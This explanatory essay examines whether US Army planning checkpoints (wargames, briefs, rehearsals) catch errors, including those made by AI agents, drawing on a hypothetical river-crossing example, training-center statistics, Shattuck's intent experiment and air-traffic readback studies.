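# Do the Army's planning checkpoints stop errors made by AI agents?

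## The checks in Army planning and what it takes to reset an error

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is the seven-step method a US Army staff uses to turn a mission into an order. Battalions, which have several hundred soldiers, and all larger headquarters use it. Companies and platoons have no staff and follow a shorter procedure. At set points, work pauses so that people can examine the plan. Staff officers play out each candidate plan against an imagined enemy. The commander hears a recommendation and decides. The leaders who will carry out the order repeat it, explain how they intend to execute it, and practise it together.

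Those pauses developed to catch mistakes made by people. Staffs have now begun to give some of the work between pauses to agents, which are language models that use tools and documents to carry out a series of tasks, each building on earlier output. An agent can misread a map or an order just as a captain can. Someone at the next pause then has to find the mistake and have the plan corrected, or the commander may approve the plan with the mistake still in it.

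*Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook for junior leaders, says in its foreword that when a staff does not know the planning steps well, "errors committed early in the process become increasingly problematic as planning continues". This happens through an error chain, in which a mistake in one planning product is taken as given in later ones.

Two field manuals contain the current rules. FM 5-0, on planning and orders, covers the seven steps of the MDMP. Its latest edition dates from 4 November 2024, and Captain Aleksandrs Schuler cites that edition in *War-Gaming*, a 2025 article in the Army professional journal Protection. FM 6-0, on how commanders and staffs organise their work, came out in a new edition in May 2022, according to Soldier Systems. Its Appendix C covers rehearsals, and *The Warfighter Handbook* (2025) refers small-unit leaders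 to it. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) covered both planning and staff organisation until the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) took over its planning chapters. The Center for Army Lessons Learned has since issued a newer planning handbook. The method has changed little, and the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on large-scale combat, still treats the MDMP as the primary planning process for division staffs.

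### Seven steps to a bridge

In a hypothetical case, a brigade wants to cross a river. Its commander orders a battalion in wheeled vehicles to seize a bridge at 0500 so the rest of the brigade can follow. A small enemy force holds the bridge, and an enemy reserve is two hours' drive away.

Step one is receipt of mission. The executive officer, the battalion's second in command, works out how many hours the staff can spend on each later step. The commander gives initial guidance, and the staff sends the three companies a first warning order with the type of operation, the general location and a rough timeline.

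Mission analysis comes next, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned divides it into eighteen steps. The staff reads the brigade's order closely, studies the ground and the enemy, lists the battalion's tasks, counts its vehicles and engineers, and separates facts from assumptions. It passes on a mission statement, the commander's intent (a short statement of the purpose and the result the commander wants), planning guidance, and the criteria for comparing options later. The staff also sends the companies a second warning order. Its working papers include the travel time from the battalion's assembly area to the bridge.

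In step three, the staff develops courses of action (COAs). Each COA is a possible way to carry out the mission, presented as a sketch and a written statement. The battalion's staff draws up two. The northern COA follows a 30-kilometre route, with the last ten kilometres on a forest track. The southern COA follows a 40-kilometre route, all on paved road.

In step four, COA analysis, the staff wargames each COA against the enemy and records the results in a synchronization matrix, a table of what every unit does at every hour. In step five, planners score each COA against the criteria in a decision matrix and recommend one. The commander chooses in step six. In step seven, the staff writes up the chosen COA as an operation order, with annexes for artillery, supply and other functions, and issues the order to the companies, whose leaders then write their own.

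### The five checkpoints

At five checkpoints on that line, people examine a plan before work continues. The wargame and the decision brief test the plan. The confirmation brief and the backbrief mainly test whether subordinates understand it, and the rehearsal tests both the plan and their understanding.

In the wargame, the operations officer plays the battalion and the intelligence officer plays the enemy, while officers for artillery, supply and communications join when the plan reaches their areas. The executive officer usually runs the session and settles disputes. Each turn consists of an action, a reaction and a counteraction, so the players test the plan against an enemy response. They look for flaws such as a plan that depends on the enemy not reacting or on two companies using the same road at once. A planner writing in Small Wars Journal quotes the doctrinal purpose as finding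 "difficulties or coordination problems as well as probable consequences of planned actions". Schuler would add dice to introduce fuel leaks, jammed weapons and misunderstood orders, so that the staff also has to deal with problems it had not considered.

Most of what goes into the war game comes from earlier steps. Schuler counts the terrain overlay and the template of enemy positions, both products of the staff's earlier work, among the useful inputs. The Marine Corps uses a planning method that closely resembles the Army's, and Marine Corps University's *5-30 COA WG Tips* suggests that players use the enemy courses of action that the intelligence section has already developed and had approved. This keeps the game from turning into an argument, but it also leaves those products unexamined. The staff also chooses how much ground to play. Doctrine offers three methods, and the narrowest,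 the box, confines the game to one critical area such as a crossing site. If the battalion draws its box around the bridge, the game leaves out the march.

The results of the war game then go almost straight into the order. According to *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming*, doctrine implies that a single session makes each COA ready for use in an order without further analysis, but this is unrealistic for any headquarters above battalion.

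In step six, the decision brief, the staff presents its comparison of the COAs and recommends one to the commander. *Military Briefing*, a U.S. Marine Corps training handout, gives the typical form: three COAs that accomplish the same mission in different ways, each with its strengths and weaknesses. Commanders do their own mission analysis while the staff works, partly so that they can judge the staff's work quickly, and they compare the recommendation with that analysis. This is the point to catch a staff that has grown attached to one option or misjudged how much risk the commander will accept. The scoring can also mislead. In April 2016, almost two years after publishing FM 6-0, the U.S. Army issued a change to correct errors in how to weight the evaluation criteria.

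The confirmation brief immediately follows the order. Each company commander tells the battalion commander their understanding of the intent, the company's task and purpose, and how its mission relates to those of the other units, according to *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, an Army newsletter chapter that follows the 1997 manual FM 101-5. The brief is meant to catch misunderstandings by comparing what the commander meant with what the subordinate heard. Doug Crissman, a retired major general, writes in the business magazine Chief Executive (*I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me What You've Heard*) that the briefs take a few minutes each and come before subordinates have gone far in planning their own parts.

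In a backbrief, the company commander again briefs the battalion commander, but now presents a plan. The battalion commander checks whether that plan fits the intent and would achieve what the battalion needs. According to the newsletter chapter, the backbrief can also expose problems in the battalion commander's own concept. It mainly tests understanding, but it can reveal such problems because the subordinate has by then done some fresh work on the plan. Marine doctrine separates the two briefs less clearly. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, the confirmation brief already covers gaps in the plan and how subordinates intend to carry it out.

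The last check is the combined arms rehearsal, which brings all the units together after the companies have issued their own orders. Leaders talk or walk through the operation in sequence, each describing what their unit does while the others listen. They compare the companies' plans with one another and with the commander's intent, looking for conflicts between plans that each made sense alone, such as artillery firing on a wood that a company has just entered. Rehearsals range from a full practice with every soldier and vehicle to a session with a map or over the radio. The newsletter chapter describes the terrain model as the most popular technique. It is a scale copy of the ground on which leaders move markers or themselves.

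That is how the checkpoints work on paper, and training-center records show staffs carrying them out much less fully.

### One wrong travel time

Suppose that during mission analysis a young officer calculates the time for the northern march by applying one speed, 20 kilometres an hour, to all 30 kilometres, and gets 90 minutes. The march actually takes three hours: one for the first 20 kilometres and two for the last ten, which are forest track where vehicles manage only five kilometres an hour. The southern route, 40 kilometres of paved road, takes two hours.

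The error therefore makes the battalion late and also reverses the order of the two COAs, since the northern route looks half an hour faster than the southern but is really an hour slower. It also spreads, because once the figure is in the staff's papers, other officers use it in their own work.

| Planning product | Effect of the 90-minute figure | What a correction at this stage must reach |
|---|---|---|
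| Working papers of mission analysis | One line among the facts | That line |
| COA statements and sketches | Northern COA departs at 0330 | The northern COA |
| Synchronization matrix | Artillery opens fire on the bridge at 0450, and engineers and supply follow the same clock | The matrix and the wargame behind it |
| Decision matrix | North beats south on speed | The scores and the recommendation |
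| Approved COA | Commander picks north, and the companies begin to prepare | The decision and the companies' preparations |
| Operation order | Wrong times in the main text and the annexes | Every time in the order |
| Company orders | Three separate schedules for waking, fuelling and moving | All of this, with a few hours left |

If nobody notices the error, the artillery opens fire at 0450 and alerts the enemy reserve, which can reach the bridge at 0650. Under the plan, the battalion gets there at 0500 and has almost two hours to prepare for the counterattack. It actually arrives at 0630, long after its artillery support has ended, and has twenty minutes to prepare.

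Preparation cannot wait for a finished plan, so commanders use warning orders to start movements and reconnaissance early. A figure from mission analysis, such as a travel time, can therefore leave the headquarters and shape what companies do before the staff has held any of the five checkpoints. The commander hears a mission analysis briefing at the end of step two and might question the figure then, when correcting it means changing one line. But an officer listening to a long briefing has little reason to question a travel time unless it looks odd.

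### Four conditions for a reset

Agents now do several of the jobs in this example. In experiments and exercises in 2025 and 2026, they drafted mission analysis briefs, proposed courses of action, wrote parts of staff products and refereed wargames. An agent could make the same mistake as the young officer. In a full human staff, the artillery planner and the supply officer both work with the march time, and either may have driven on a forest track and so might notice the error. If one agent, or several running on the same model, writes the estimate, the courses of action, the matrix and the slides, there are fewer of these chance checks. Human staffs are not ideal either. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, wrote that battalion planners are often young and inexperienced, and that typically one primary planner concentrates on movement and maneuver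 while the other parts of the plan stay thin.

A checkpoint resets an error when the people there find it, send the plan back and have everything based on the error corrected. Four conditions have to hold for this to happen.

1. The check can see the error. Something at the event has to bring the wrong figure up against a fact that contradicts it. In a confirmation brief the company commander says "depart at 0330", the battalion commander's order has 0330 in it too, and the two match perfectly. On a terrain model the marker reaches the bridge at 0500 because the person moving it follows the order. *The Warfighter Handbook* advises leaders to rehearse on terrain that resembles the actual ground and in similar light, and a rehearsal of that kind, with real vehicles on a real track, would expose the mistake in the first kilometre.

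2. The checker does not share the error's cause. An independent check is one whose chance of missing an error does not rise with whatever produced the error. Say the young officer used the wrong speed because the terrain overlay shows the forest track as a road. A company commander who calculates the march afresh from the same overlay will also get 90 minutes, and will sincerely report having checked it. Somebody who has driven the track is independent in the sense that counts. So is a commander whose private analysis rests on other sources, but not one who has simply read the staff's papers earlier than everyone else. With agents, automation bias can also break independence. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, and it makes a reader less likely to question a figure precisely because a machine produced it.

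3. Someone has the time and the authority to send the plan back. The newsletter chapter on rehearsals contains a practical answer on authority. A commander who cannot attend every subordinate rehearsal goes to the one for the main effort and sends the operations officer and the command sergeant major to the others, so that a person who may change the plan is present when a problem comes up. Time is harder to supply. If a company commander finds the discrepancy at 2100, and the corrected northern march has to start at 0200, the battalion has five hours to rewrite an order that took it a day or more to produce.

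4. The staff redoes the work built on the error. Moving the northern departure from 0330 to 0200 puts the battalion at the bridge on time, and everyone may feel that the matter is closed. Yet the commander chose the northern route partly because it was faster, which it never was, and nobody has reopened that choice. The supply schedule may still run on the old clock too. The Center for Army Lessons Learned treats mission analysis as a continuous effort that staffs re-evaluate as new information arrives, so nothing in the method prevents a return to step two. The obstacle is the number of hours it costs.

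A checkpoint ratifies an error, rather than resetting it, when the error passes through and the plan gains authority from the review. At the end of mission analysis, the 90-minute figure is one officer's estimate, and any sergeant who knows forest tracks could dispute it. After the decision brief, it is part of the commander's choice. After the confirmation briefs, three company commanders have repeated the departure time aloud, and at the rehearsal a dozen leaders have watched the markers arrive on schedule. None of them has measured the road, but a lieutenant who doubts the figure that evening has to contradict them all.

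## How wargames and rehearsals work out at the training centers

The Army sends its brigades to training centers to fight a live opponent. At the best known, the National Training Center (NTC) at Fort Irwin, California, a visiting brigade spends about two weeks in the desert fighting a resident unit that plays the enemy. These visits are called rotations, and most of their battles use lasers instead of ammunition. Observer-controllers, who are experienced officers and sergeants, follow the brigade as it plans and fights, and the brigade takes home a package of their notes. The notes are good evidence of how wargames and rehearsals go in practice, because the observers see a staff check its plan and soon afterwards see the enemy exploit what the staff missed.

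### Steps that staffs left out

Staffs at the NTC are short of time, and Garcia (1993), in *The Requirement for an Abbreviated Military Decision-Making Process in Doctrine*, examined what they gave up to save it. One team of observers followed a battalion and its parent brigade through two battles. Both staffs saved time by skipping steps rather than doing them faster. Typically the commander, the executive officer and the operations officer developed a single plan among themselves, whether or not they knew much about the enemy. A larger team from the Center for Army Lessons Learned spent ten days of rotation 90-3 with a brigade and both its task forces, which are battalions with other units attached. Over five battles, this team also saw staffs skip steps or do them poorly. The officers did not know the process in detail or decide early which steps mattered most.

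Garcia also counted how often staffs wargamed and how often they developed more than one COA, using the take-home packages of thirteen battalions and five brigades from seven rotations between 1989 and 1992. Staffs held no wargame 71% of the time, and only a quarter of the wargames they held were effective, so a staff held an effective one about 7% of the time. They developed more than one COA only 45% of the time, so more than half the time the commander had no alternatives to choose from at the decision brief.

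These numbers are rough. The observers did not use a common form, a single analyst classified their remarks, and the observers naturally focused on faults because their notes were meant to help units improve. But an earlier survey supports the same conclusion. In 1988 the Center for Army Lessons Learned found that staffs wargamed 37% of the time in one rotation and 60% in another. The 60% figure drops to 33% without one battalion that wargamed every time it planned.

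Skipping steps did not help units much. Doctrine limits a staff to one third of the available time so that subordinates can have the rest, and 55% of units in the 1988 survey kept to that limit. But units accomplished their mission and specified tasks only 30% of the time. One brigade in Garcia's records did no wargaming and issued its order after two hours, orally and without map graphics.

Scudder (1993), in *Synchronization and the Division OPORD Training Program*, used a larger set of 157 task force missions at the NTC, from June 1991 to May 1993. The measure was synchronization, which means arranging activities in time and space so that their effects come together at the decisive point. It was deficient in over 75% of the missions. Four other figures lie behind this one:

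- 71% of staffs did a faulty mission analysis.
- 84% of intelligence officers did not complete their study of the enemy and the ground.
- Over 84% of staffs did not wargame adequately.
- 62% of task forces held ineffective rehearsals.

The four figures average 75.25, so the headline figure appears to be their mean rather than a separate count of failed missions. The separate figures are more useful here. If the last two cover the same missions, at least 46% of the task forces had both an inadequate wargame and an ineffective rehearsal, because 84 and 62 add up to 146 and the groups must overlap by at least the excess over 100. In those missions, an error missed in the wargame had no effective rehearsal to catch it.

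Scudder adds that in 108 simulated battles, 82% of the task forces lost more than half their combat power, and links these losses to the poor planning. The figure alone doesn't prove that link, because the opposing force fights on home ground all year and would hurt a well-prepared battalion too.

In the ineffective rehearsals that observers described, the commander and the operations officer often used the rehearsal as their wargame and decided tactics by committee, usually without analysing what the enemy might do. One observer described a rehearsal where supply was forgotten altogether as "an opportunity to include implied tasks overlooked in mission analysis".

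According to *Types of Rehearsals*, an Army training text with figures from the early 1990s, 38% of task forces at the training centers used the backbrief as their only rehearsal. A backbrief reveals some problems with carrying out the plan, but fewer than a rehearsal in which people physically act it out, because units don't have to practice moving in time with each other. Shattuck's experiment on commander's intent, described next, tested what this kind of conversation can catch.

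### A timetable with no enemy in it

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Hussey, an observer at the Army's training center in Germany, describes in *Skills and Development of the Battle Staff* how staff officers learn. They learn the planning process first, then how to make products such as orders and overlays, and only much later how to fit everyone's work together. Most of the staffs Hussey watched were in the middle of this progression. They could produce an order but were uncomfortable with wargaming, so to keep to the timeline they went straight from the COA to writing the order. Officers went off to their laptops for hours and came back with a diskette when the executive officer shouted for their part. Some staffs would, in Hussey's words, "synchronize instead of wargame", meaning that they arranged their own units' activities on a timetable and left the enemy out.

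Doctrine once encouraged this. Garcia found that the manual then in force, from 1984, described the wargame as something the commander pictures and gave the staff no part in it. An instructor who taught future commanders told Garcia that many of them called their method a "gut feeling". Doctrine no longer encourages this, because the current method has the intelligence officer play the enemy.

The same fault still appeared one checkpoint later, in rehearsals, according to *Needs Emphasis Trends*, a compilation of NTC observations from the late 1990s. Task forces often used the rehearsal to make up for a lack of wargaming. The rehearsal then lost its focus, and leaders changed the plan several times and could not verify the one they already had. In most rehearsals the enemy did exactly what the unit wanted. An entire company normally came through the breach (the gap that engineers clear in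 an obstacle) without a casualty and reached an objective where the whole opposing force was already destroyed. Many task force rehearsals were only a briefing by the commander or the operations officer. The compilation lists only weaknesses, so it doesn't show how many rehearsals went well.

### The attack on Objective Omaha

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *How to Master Wargaming* (2019) puts these patterns into a teaching story, which opens with a battalion at the NTC on the evening after a bad attack. Unlike the percentages, the story follows one omission from the wargame to the battlefield. It is not a record of a particular battle, since it is set in the "present day" and its characters explain their own mistakes in a convenient order, and it cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

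The battalion had to clear Objective Omaha so that an armored task force could pass through and finish the brigade's attack. Alpha Company would drive to a firing position and shoot at the defenders while other companies broke through an obstacle in front of them. To get the order out quickly, the executive officer limited the wargame to the fight at the objective. The staff assumed that Alpha Company could reach its position quickly. Speed was one of the criteria for the plan, and nobody considered that there might be enemy forces forward of the obstacle.

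Enemy tanks were on the firing position itself. They disabled two of the lead platoon's tanks and destroyed an infantry fighting vehicle while the company was still moving. The operations officer assigned mortars to suppress them, and the mortars lost a vehicle and used half their ammunition. Alpha Company had to fight for the position and reached it with six tanks and three fighting vehicles. It no longer had enough ammunition to suppress the defenders, so artillery had to shift to an enemy platoon on the far right. This delayed the smoke screen on the main objective by about 40 minutes, perhaps more, and the smoke was thinning while the breach was still under way. Bravo Company's tanks then went to help Delta Company, and the mortars meant for the final assault went to the breach. In the wargame, one tank company and 45 minutes of artillery and smoke had won this fight. The battalion did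 clear Omaha in the field, but with heavy losses.

The staff relied on later checks to catch earlier mistakes, so leaving the march out of the wargame seemed safe with the combined arms rehearsal still to come. They filled in the synchronization matrix, reviewed the table that links the commander's decisions to events, and found everything perfect. The executive officer privately recalled that "The enemy died where and when we wanted it to" and that the rehearsal could catch anything the staff had missed. At the rehearsal, the leaders tried to deal with a fight for the firing position. But by then the artillery schedule, the smoke and the ammunition estimates were all based on a quick, unopposed move, and judging by the battle, nobody had reworked them.

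The wargame did not reveal the error because the staff had left out the ground where it lay, just as a box drawn around the bridge would in the river-crossing example. The rehearsal revealed the problem, but too late for the staff to redo the work built on it. Meanwhile, the staff could count a completed matrix and a rehearsal in the plan's favour. The executive officer remembered the wargame as "a breeze", which at the time must have seemed like another point in the plan's favour. At the review that night, the commander concluded that the battalion cannot leave its wargaming until the rehearsal.

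### Newer records

The Army's most recent reports cover larger headquarters. Its Mission Command Training Program runs exercises in which real division and corps staffs fight a simulated battle. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) covers four such exercises. It does not discuss the combined arms rehearsal or report how often staffs skip the wargame, so it cannot be used to confirm or correct the older percentages.

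It does contain three observations about weak checks. Division planners often decide early that they need a special task force for reconnaissance and security, but rarely check their assumptions about it in the wargame. The task force may then be unsuited to its purpose or worn out after the first phase. Artillery staffs usually hold a technical rehearsal, which tests whether a request for fire travels through the digital systems from the sensor to the guns. But many plan it badly, and the details often do not reach subordinate units.

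The third observation concerns the backbrief. Senior commanders in these exercises often met in a closed session to discuss the situation, and people then treated the guidance from that session as an approved backbrief. The observers object that this "omits a critical check" on whether the plan fits together and still meets the commander's intent, so the plan was treated as approved without having been checked. Only the plans team works from the new guidance, while the rest of the staff continues with the old. Planners then develop most of the products, including the synchronization matrix, in isolation.

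For the following year, *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) presents observations from five exercises, and its first chapter is on experimentation. The foreword doesn't mention wargames or rehearsals, but that isn't evidence of how well they went.

The complaints at the NTC continued well after the 1990s. In Fires Bulletin (2018), the center's senior artillery trainer wrote that observers had for years been telling units after a rehearsal that they had done a good backbrief but not a rehearsal. The trainer had some sympathy for the units, because a rehearsal only works if everyone already understands the plan, the pace at the NTC seldom allows that, and rehearsing a plan that people barely understand wastes their time. On this view, some of the 38% who stopped at the backbrief used their time sensibly, although they still did not examine the clashes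 between their companies' plans.

Bies (2024), in *Defining Conditions for Success*, reports that battalion and brigade commanders at the NTC commonly hear that they need to "set conditions", meaning to complete the preparations an operation depends on. Each headquarters first has to define those conditions. Bies calls them "The Hidden Wargaming Output" in the subtitle, and a battalion that cannot name its conditions has probably not held a wargame that produced any. At Omaha, one condition would have been that no enemy held the firing position before Alpha Company drove to it. None of these newer sources gives a rate comparable to Garcia's and Scudder's.

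### What a check finds when someone plays the enemy

The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at the NTC, takes rehearsals more seriously than most visiting units. Fawley (2025), a former squadron commander in the regiment, writes in *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* that it holds more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year and never skips one, even when time is short. Before the regiment deploys, its leaders rehearse on a large terrain board. During a battle, a few of them meet in a gully, an ordinary building or a garage, sometimes with only a map.

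The intelligence officer speaks as the enemy commander, in the first person, and announces which units will attack, when they will cross the line and what they want to take. The regiment's leaders answer in order. Whoever would see the movement says where they would see it from and how their report would get back. The fire support officer names the target this movement triggers and the battery that will fire. Engineers, air defenders and jamming specialists speak only if they have a role in that part of the fight, and the commander on the ground goes last. Then the intelligence officer estimates the losses on both sides, and the rehearsal continues with the forces that remain. Leaders do not repeat what they already covered in the order or the backbrief. The regimental commander mostly asks questions, and one of Fawley's examples is "How long will it take?"

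*Needs Emphasis Trends* lists the kinds of faults that a rehearsal like this finds. Observers at the NTC saw lookouts who could not see their assigned target or the event that was to trigger the firing. Fire support teams carried the wrong target lists, and guns were closer to their targets than their minimum range. The observers add that units often correct such faults if they rehearse. In the regiment's sequence, asking who sees the enemy column reveals that a hill blocks a lookout's view, provided the leader responsible has looked at the ground.

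The battalion at the bridge could have rehearsed this way. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy reserve, would announce that the artillery fire at 0450 had given the attack away and that the reserve would arrive at 0650. The battalion commander would ask how long the northern march takes. If a company commander had sent a scout along the forest track, the answer would be three hours, and the staff would see the plan fail at the terrain board instead of at the river. But if the company commander had read only the order, the answer would be ninety minutes, and nobody would catch the error, however hard the intelligence officer fought.

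Fawley gives the rehearsal a larger role than the commander in the Omaha story does. Because the regiment often has little time to plan, it relies on the rehearsal to make up for incomplete or rushed orders, which is close to what that commander forbids. The disagreement is partly about terms, since the regiment's rehearsal is also a wargame, with an enemy who has a will of his own, a count of losses, and the people who can change the plan present. The regiment does this about twice a month and knows every pass at Fort Irwin. But a visiting battalion that discovers a tank platoon on its firing position the evening before the attack has to rewrite its order after its companies have already made their own plans. Fawley's account is a practitioner's recommendation and does not compare battles with and without such a rehearsal.

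*Needs Emphasis Trends* gives advice that suits ordinary units better. It recommends running through the plan once with everything going well, so that each leader learns the sequence, and then again with casualties and a different enemy course of action. The task forces that its observers criticised had mostly stopped after the first run-through.

### A matrix that nobody fought for

The wargame in the Omaha story had one tangible result, a full synchronization matrix, which the staff made by going down a list of events and entering what each unit would do. A language model can do that from a COA statement in seconds, and its matrix looks the same as one a staff made after arguing all afternoon with an intelligence officer who was trying to win the wargame.

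This is true of weak and strong models alike. A weak model may put two companies on the same road at the same hour, and an alert officer may notice and question the plan. A stronger model makes fewer such mistakes, so its matrix gives less reason for doubt, although the plan has still not been tested against an enemy. A strong model could also play the enemy and look for ways to beat the plan, but that is a separate task from filling in the matrix, and the staff has to ask for it.

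Hussey suggests checking whether a staff has worked together by laying the reconnaissance plan, artillery targets, expected enemy positions and obstacles over the map of the unit's own movements. The overlay of any section that worked alone will not fit the others. But if a single agent draws all the overlays from the same COA statement, they will probably fit, even when they rely on a wrong travel time. The staff then loses this warning sign and has still not held the wargame.

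Agents may also save a staff the time that Garcia's battalions lacked, and one brigade did gain time for wargaming by having AI draft its products. But the training-center record suggests that staffs will not automatically use the extra time to wargame. Hussey's staffs avoided the wargame partly because they were bad at it. In *Needs Emphasis Trends*, observers noted that commanders often used backbriefs as rehearsals when they had time for something more thorough.

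A real wargame changes the plan, for example by raising the ammunition estimate, starting a march earlier, or adding a reserve after an unexpected enemy move. An agent can write such details into a record of a wargame that never took place, so a commander who wants to know whether anyone tested the plan learns more by asking the officer who played the enemy where the plan came closest to failing. In the battalion that attacked Omaha, that officer would have had no answer.

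## Shattuck's experiment on commander's intent and what briefing back can catch

When a battalion holds a backbrief instead of a rehearsal, it relies on a conversation to show whether its company commanders understand the plan. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer doing doctoral research at Ohio State University, tested what company commanders understood after such a conversation. The participants were the commander and four company commanders from each of four active-duty battalions: two tank, one mechanized infantry and one ground cavalry. The battalion commanders knew that the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

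1. Each battalion received a brigade order, adapted from an NTC scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write a battalion order, which included the commander's intent.
2. The company commanders had another week to write their own orders. They then briefed these back to the battalion commander.
3. An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the enemy had blocked a company from its task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, the company had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough to guide the decision in both.
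4. The battalion commander read the reports and said what each company commander ought to do.
5. Each company commander read the same reports and thought aloud, on videotape, about how to respond.
6. The battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched. Former battalion commanders watched them too, as neutral observers.

Sixteen company commanders with two reports each make 32 episodes.

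### Seventeen matches or eleven

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, reject six of the 17 and give 11 of 32, or 34%, as the main result. In three of the six, the company commanders stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because they had misread the situation report. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

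The battalion commander was content with the action 53% of the time, and the company commander chose the right action for the right reason 34% of the time. A reader who trusts commanders to judge their own intent might remove only the three coincidences from the matches, which leaves 14 of 32, or 44%. Shattuck and Woods do not report changing any response from mismatch to match.

The company commanders who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy units were. They referred to the intent statement and said they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent. Some would not act until they had more information. Others stuck to their assigned task while an event in a neighbouring area endangered the battalion's purpose. One decided to move to a new position without time to get there, and the enemy would have hit the company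 in the flank on the way. A clearer intent statement would not have prevented that mistake about time and distance, so the 34% does not measure communication alone.

With 11 matches in 32 episodes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 52% even if the episodes were independent. The real uncertainty is wider, because one badly written intent statement could spoil all eight episodes in its battalion. The 16 company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months. Length of service made no visible difference, but the sample is too small to rule one out. The investigator also chose situations in which the plan no longer applied, so the rate can't be generalized to operations that go roughly as expected.

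The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that serious disagreements about intent can survive a backbrief. All sixteen company commanders had briefed their orders back before they saw a situation report, and they had a week to prepare, far longer than a unit gets in the field. Some serious disagreements remained. Because every battalion held a backbrief, the experiment cannot show how many other disagreements the backbriefs removed.

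### Questions that begin with "what if"

A company commander can brief a plan back accurately and still not know what to do when it fails. Under Army doctrine, an intent statement should stay useful after the plan has broken down, but the statements in the experiment often contained very specific sections on method. Shattuck and Woods compare such a statement to a single path through a problem. A subordinate can repeat every step, but if the enemy blocks the path, the statement doesn't help him find another.

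Shattuck describes a brigade commander at the NTC who had written a long intent statement with a task for nearly every unit. When a battalion commander later asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied with some irritation that if this battalion failed, the next task force would not get through. His reply stated his intent much more clearly than the written version had, but he gave it only when asked.

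Shattuck and Woods suggest checking understanding by applying the intent to hypothetical situations, and Shattuck turned the experiment into a training method that does this. The executive officer writes three to five situation reports. The commander answers them on video, the subordinates do the same separately, and then they compare the tapes. It helps that the commander answers first, because a commander who had not yet settled on an answer would probably accept a different one more readily. Even after giving their own responses, commanders in the experiment accepted a substantially different one three times.

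The same kind of question can sometimes expose a factual error. In the river-crossing example, the battalion commander could ask what the company will do if it reaches the start of the forest track late. To answer, the company commander first has to work out when it should get there. At 20 kilometres an hour, a column that leaves at 0330 finishes the 20 kilometres of road at 0430, which leaves half an hour for ten kilometres of forest. Anyone who has driven on such a track would object that this is too little time. In a confirmation brief, the departure and arrival times are given together, and nobody has to work out how long each part of the march takes.

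### Facts that stay with one officer

Some gaps arise before the company commander hears anything, because the headquarters staff have not shared what they know. Kaplan (1980) studied this for the Army Research Institute in *Information Flow in Battalion Command Groups*, using thirteen battalion command groups in a computer-simulated battle. Officers playing the brigade staff briefed each battalion staff officer separately, giving each some facts that nobody else received. Each group then planned for three to four hours and briefed its company commanders. About two hours later, everyone took a 35-question multiple-choice test on those facts.

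Officers remembered 81% of what the brigade had told them directly, but only 63% of what they needed from colleagues who still knew it. That second figure varied widely between pairs of officers, from 80% of what the fire support officer needed from the intelligence officer to 17% of what the personnel officer needed from the supply officer. These extremes rest on only four questions for the best pair and two for the worst, although all thirteen groups answered them. The test also cannot separate what a colleague never mentioned from what the listener forgot.

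One of the test facts was a speed limit of 40 miles an hour on the open highway. The brigade supply officer told only the battalion supply officer, who was supposed to tell the battalion commander and then put the limit into the order for the companies. Company commanders received 78% of what they needed from the battalion commander and the operations officer, but only 35% from the supply officer. The battalion commander received 58% of the information needed from the supply officer. If a company commander leaves the speed limit out of a confirmation brief, there is a fair chance the person listening does not know about it either.

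Kaplan also found that battalion commanders who got more of their own information across received less from their staffs, with a correlation of −0.68 across the thirteen groups. A few commanders interrupted and corrected their officers. A commander who uses a backbrief to explain the plan again may also learn less from the officers giving it.

Taken together, the two studies suggest which gaps each kind of brief can expose.

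| Gap | Confirmation brief | Backbrief with "what if" questions |
|---|---|---|
| The company commander heard the wrong time or task | Exposes it, if the battalion commander notices | Exposes it |
| Both commanders use a term such as "delay" but mean different things by it | Does not, since the words match | Exposes it when the company commander describes what the company will do |
| They would act differently if the plan failed | Does not, since the subject never comes up | Exposes it |
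| Only the supply officer knows a fact that both commanders need | Does not | Exposes it if the supply officer is in the room and a question turns on the fact |
| The order contains a wrong fact | Confirms it | Exposes it only if someone knows better from another source |

### How often listeners notice a wrong readback

Briefing back catches even the easiest of these gaps, a misheard time or task, only if the battalion commander notices it. The nearest comparison with a measured rate of how often listeners notice such errors is air traffic control, where a pilot repeats an instruction and the controller checks this "readback" against what he or she said.

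Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 48 hours of tape from eight facilities that handle aircraft near airports. Pilots made 81 readback errors, and controllers missed 32 of them, or 40%. They missed 3 of the 14 wrong altitudes but 16 of the 29 wrong headings. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, report that controllers corrected 66% of readback errors on average, but the rate varied from 89% for aircraft between airports to 50% for aircraft on the ground. In the most recent count, *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) found nine errors in ten hours of tape from June 2016, of which controllers missed two. One study found that controllers missed 92% of errors, far more than in the others, but Chen,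 Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that a different way of counting may explain the result.

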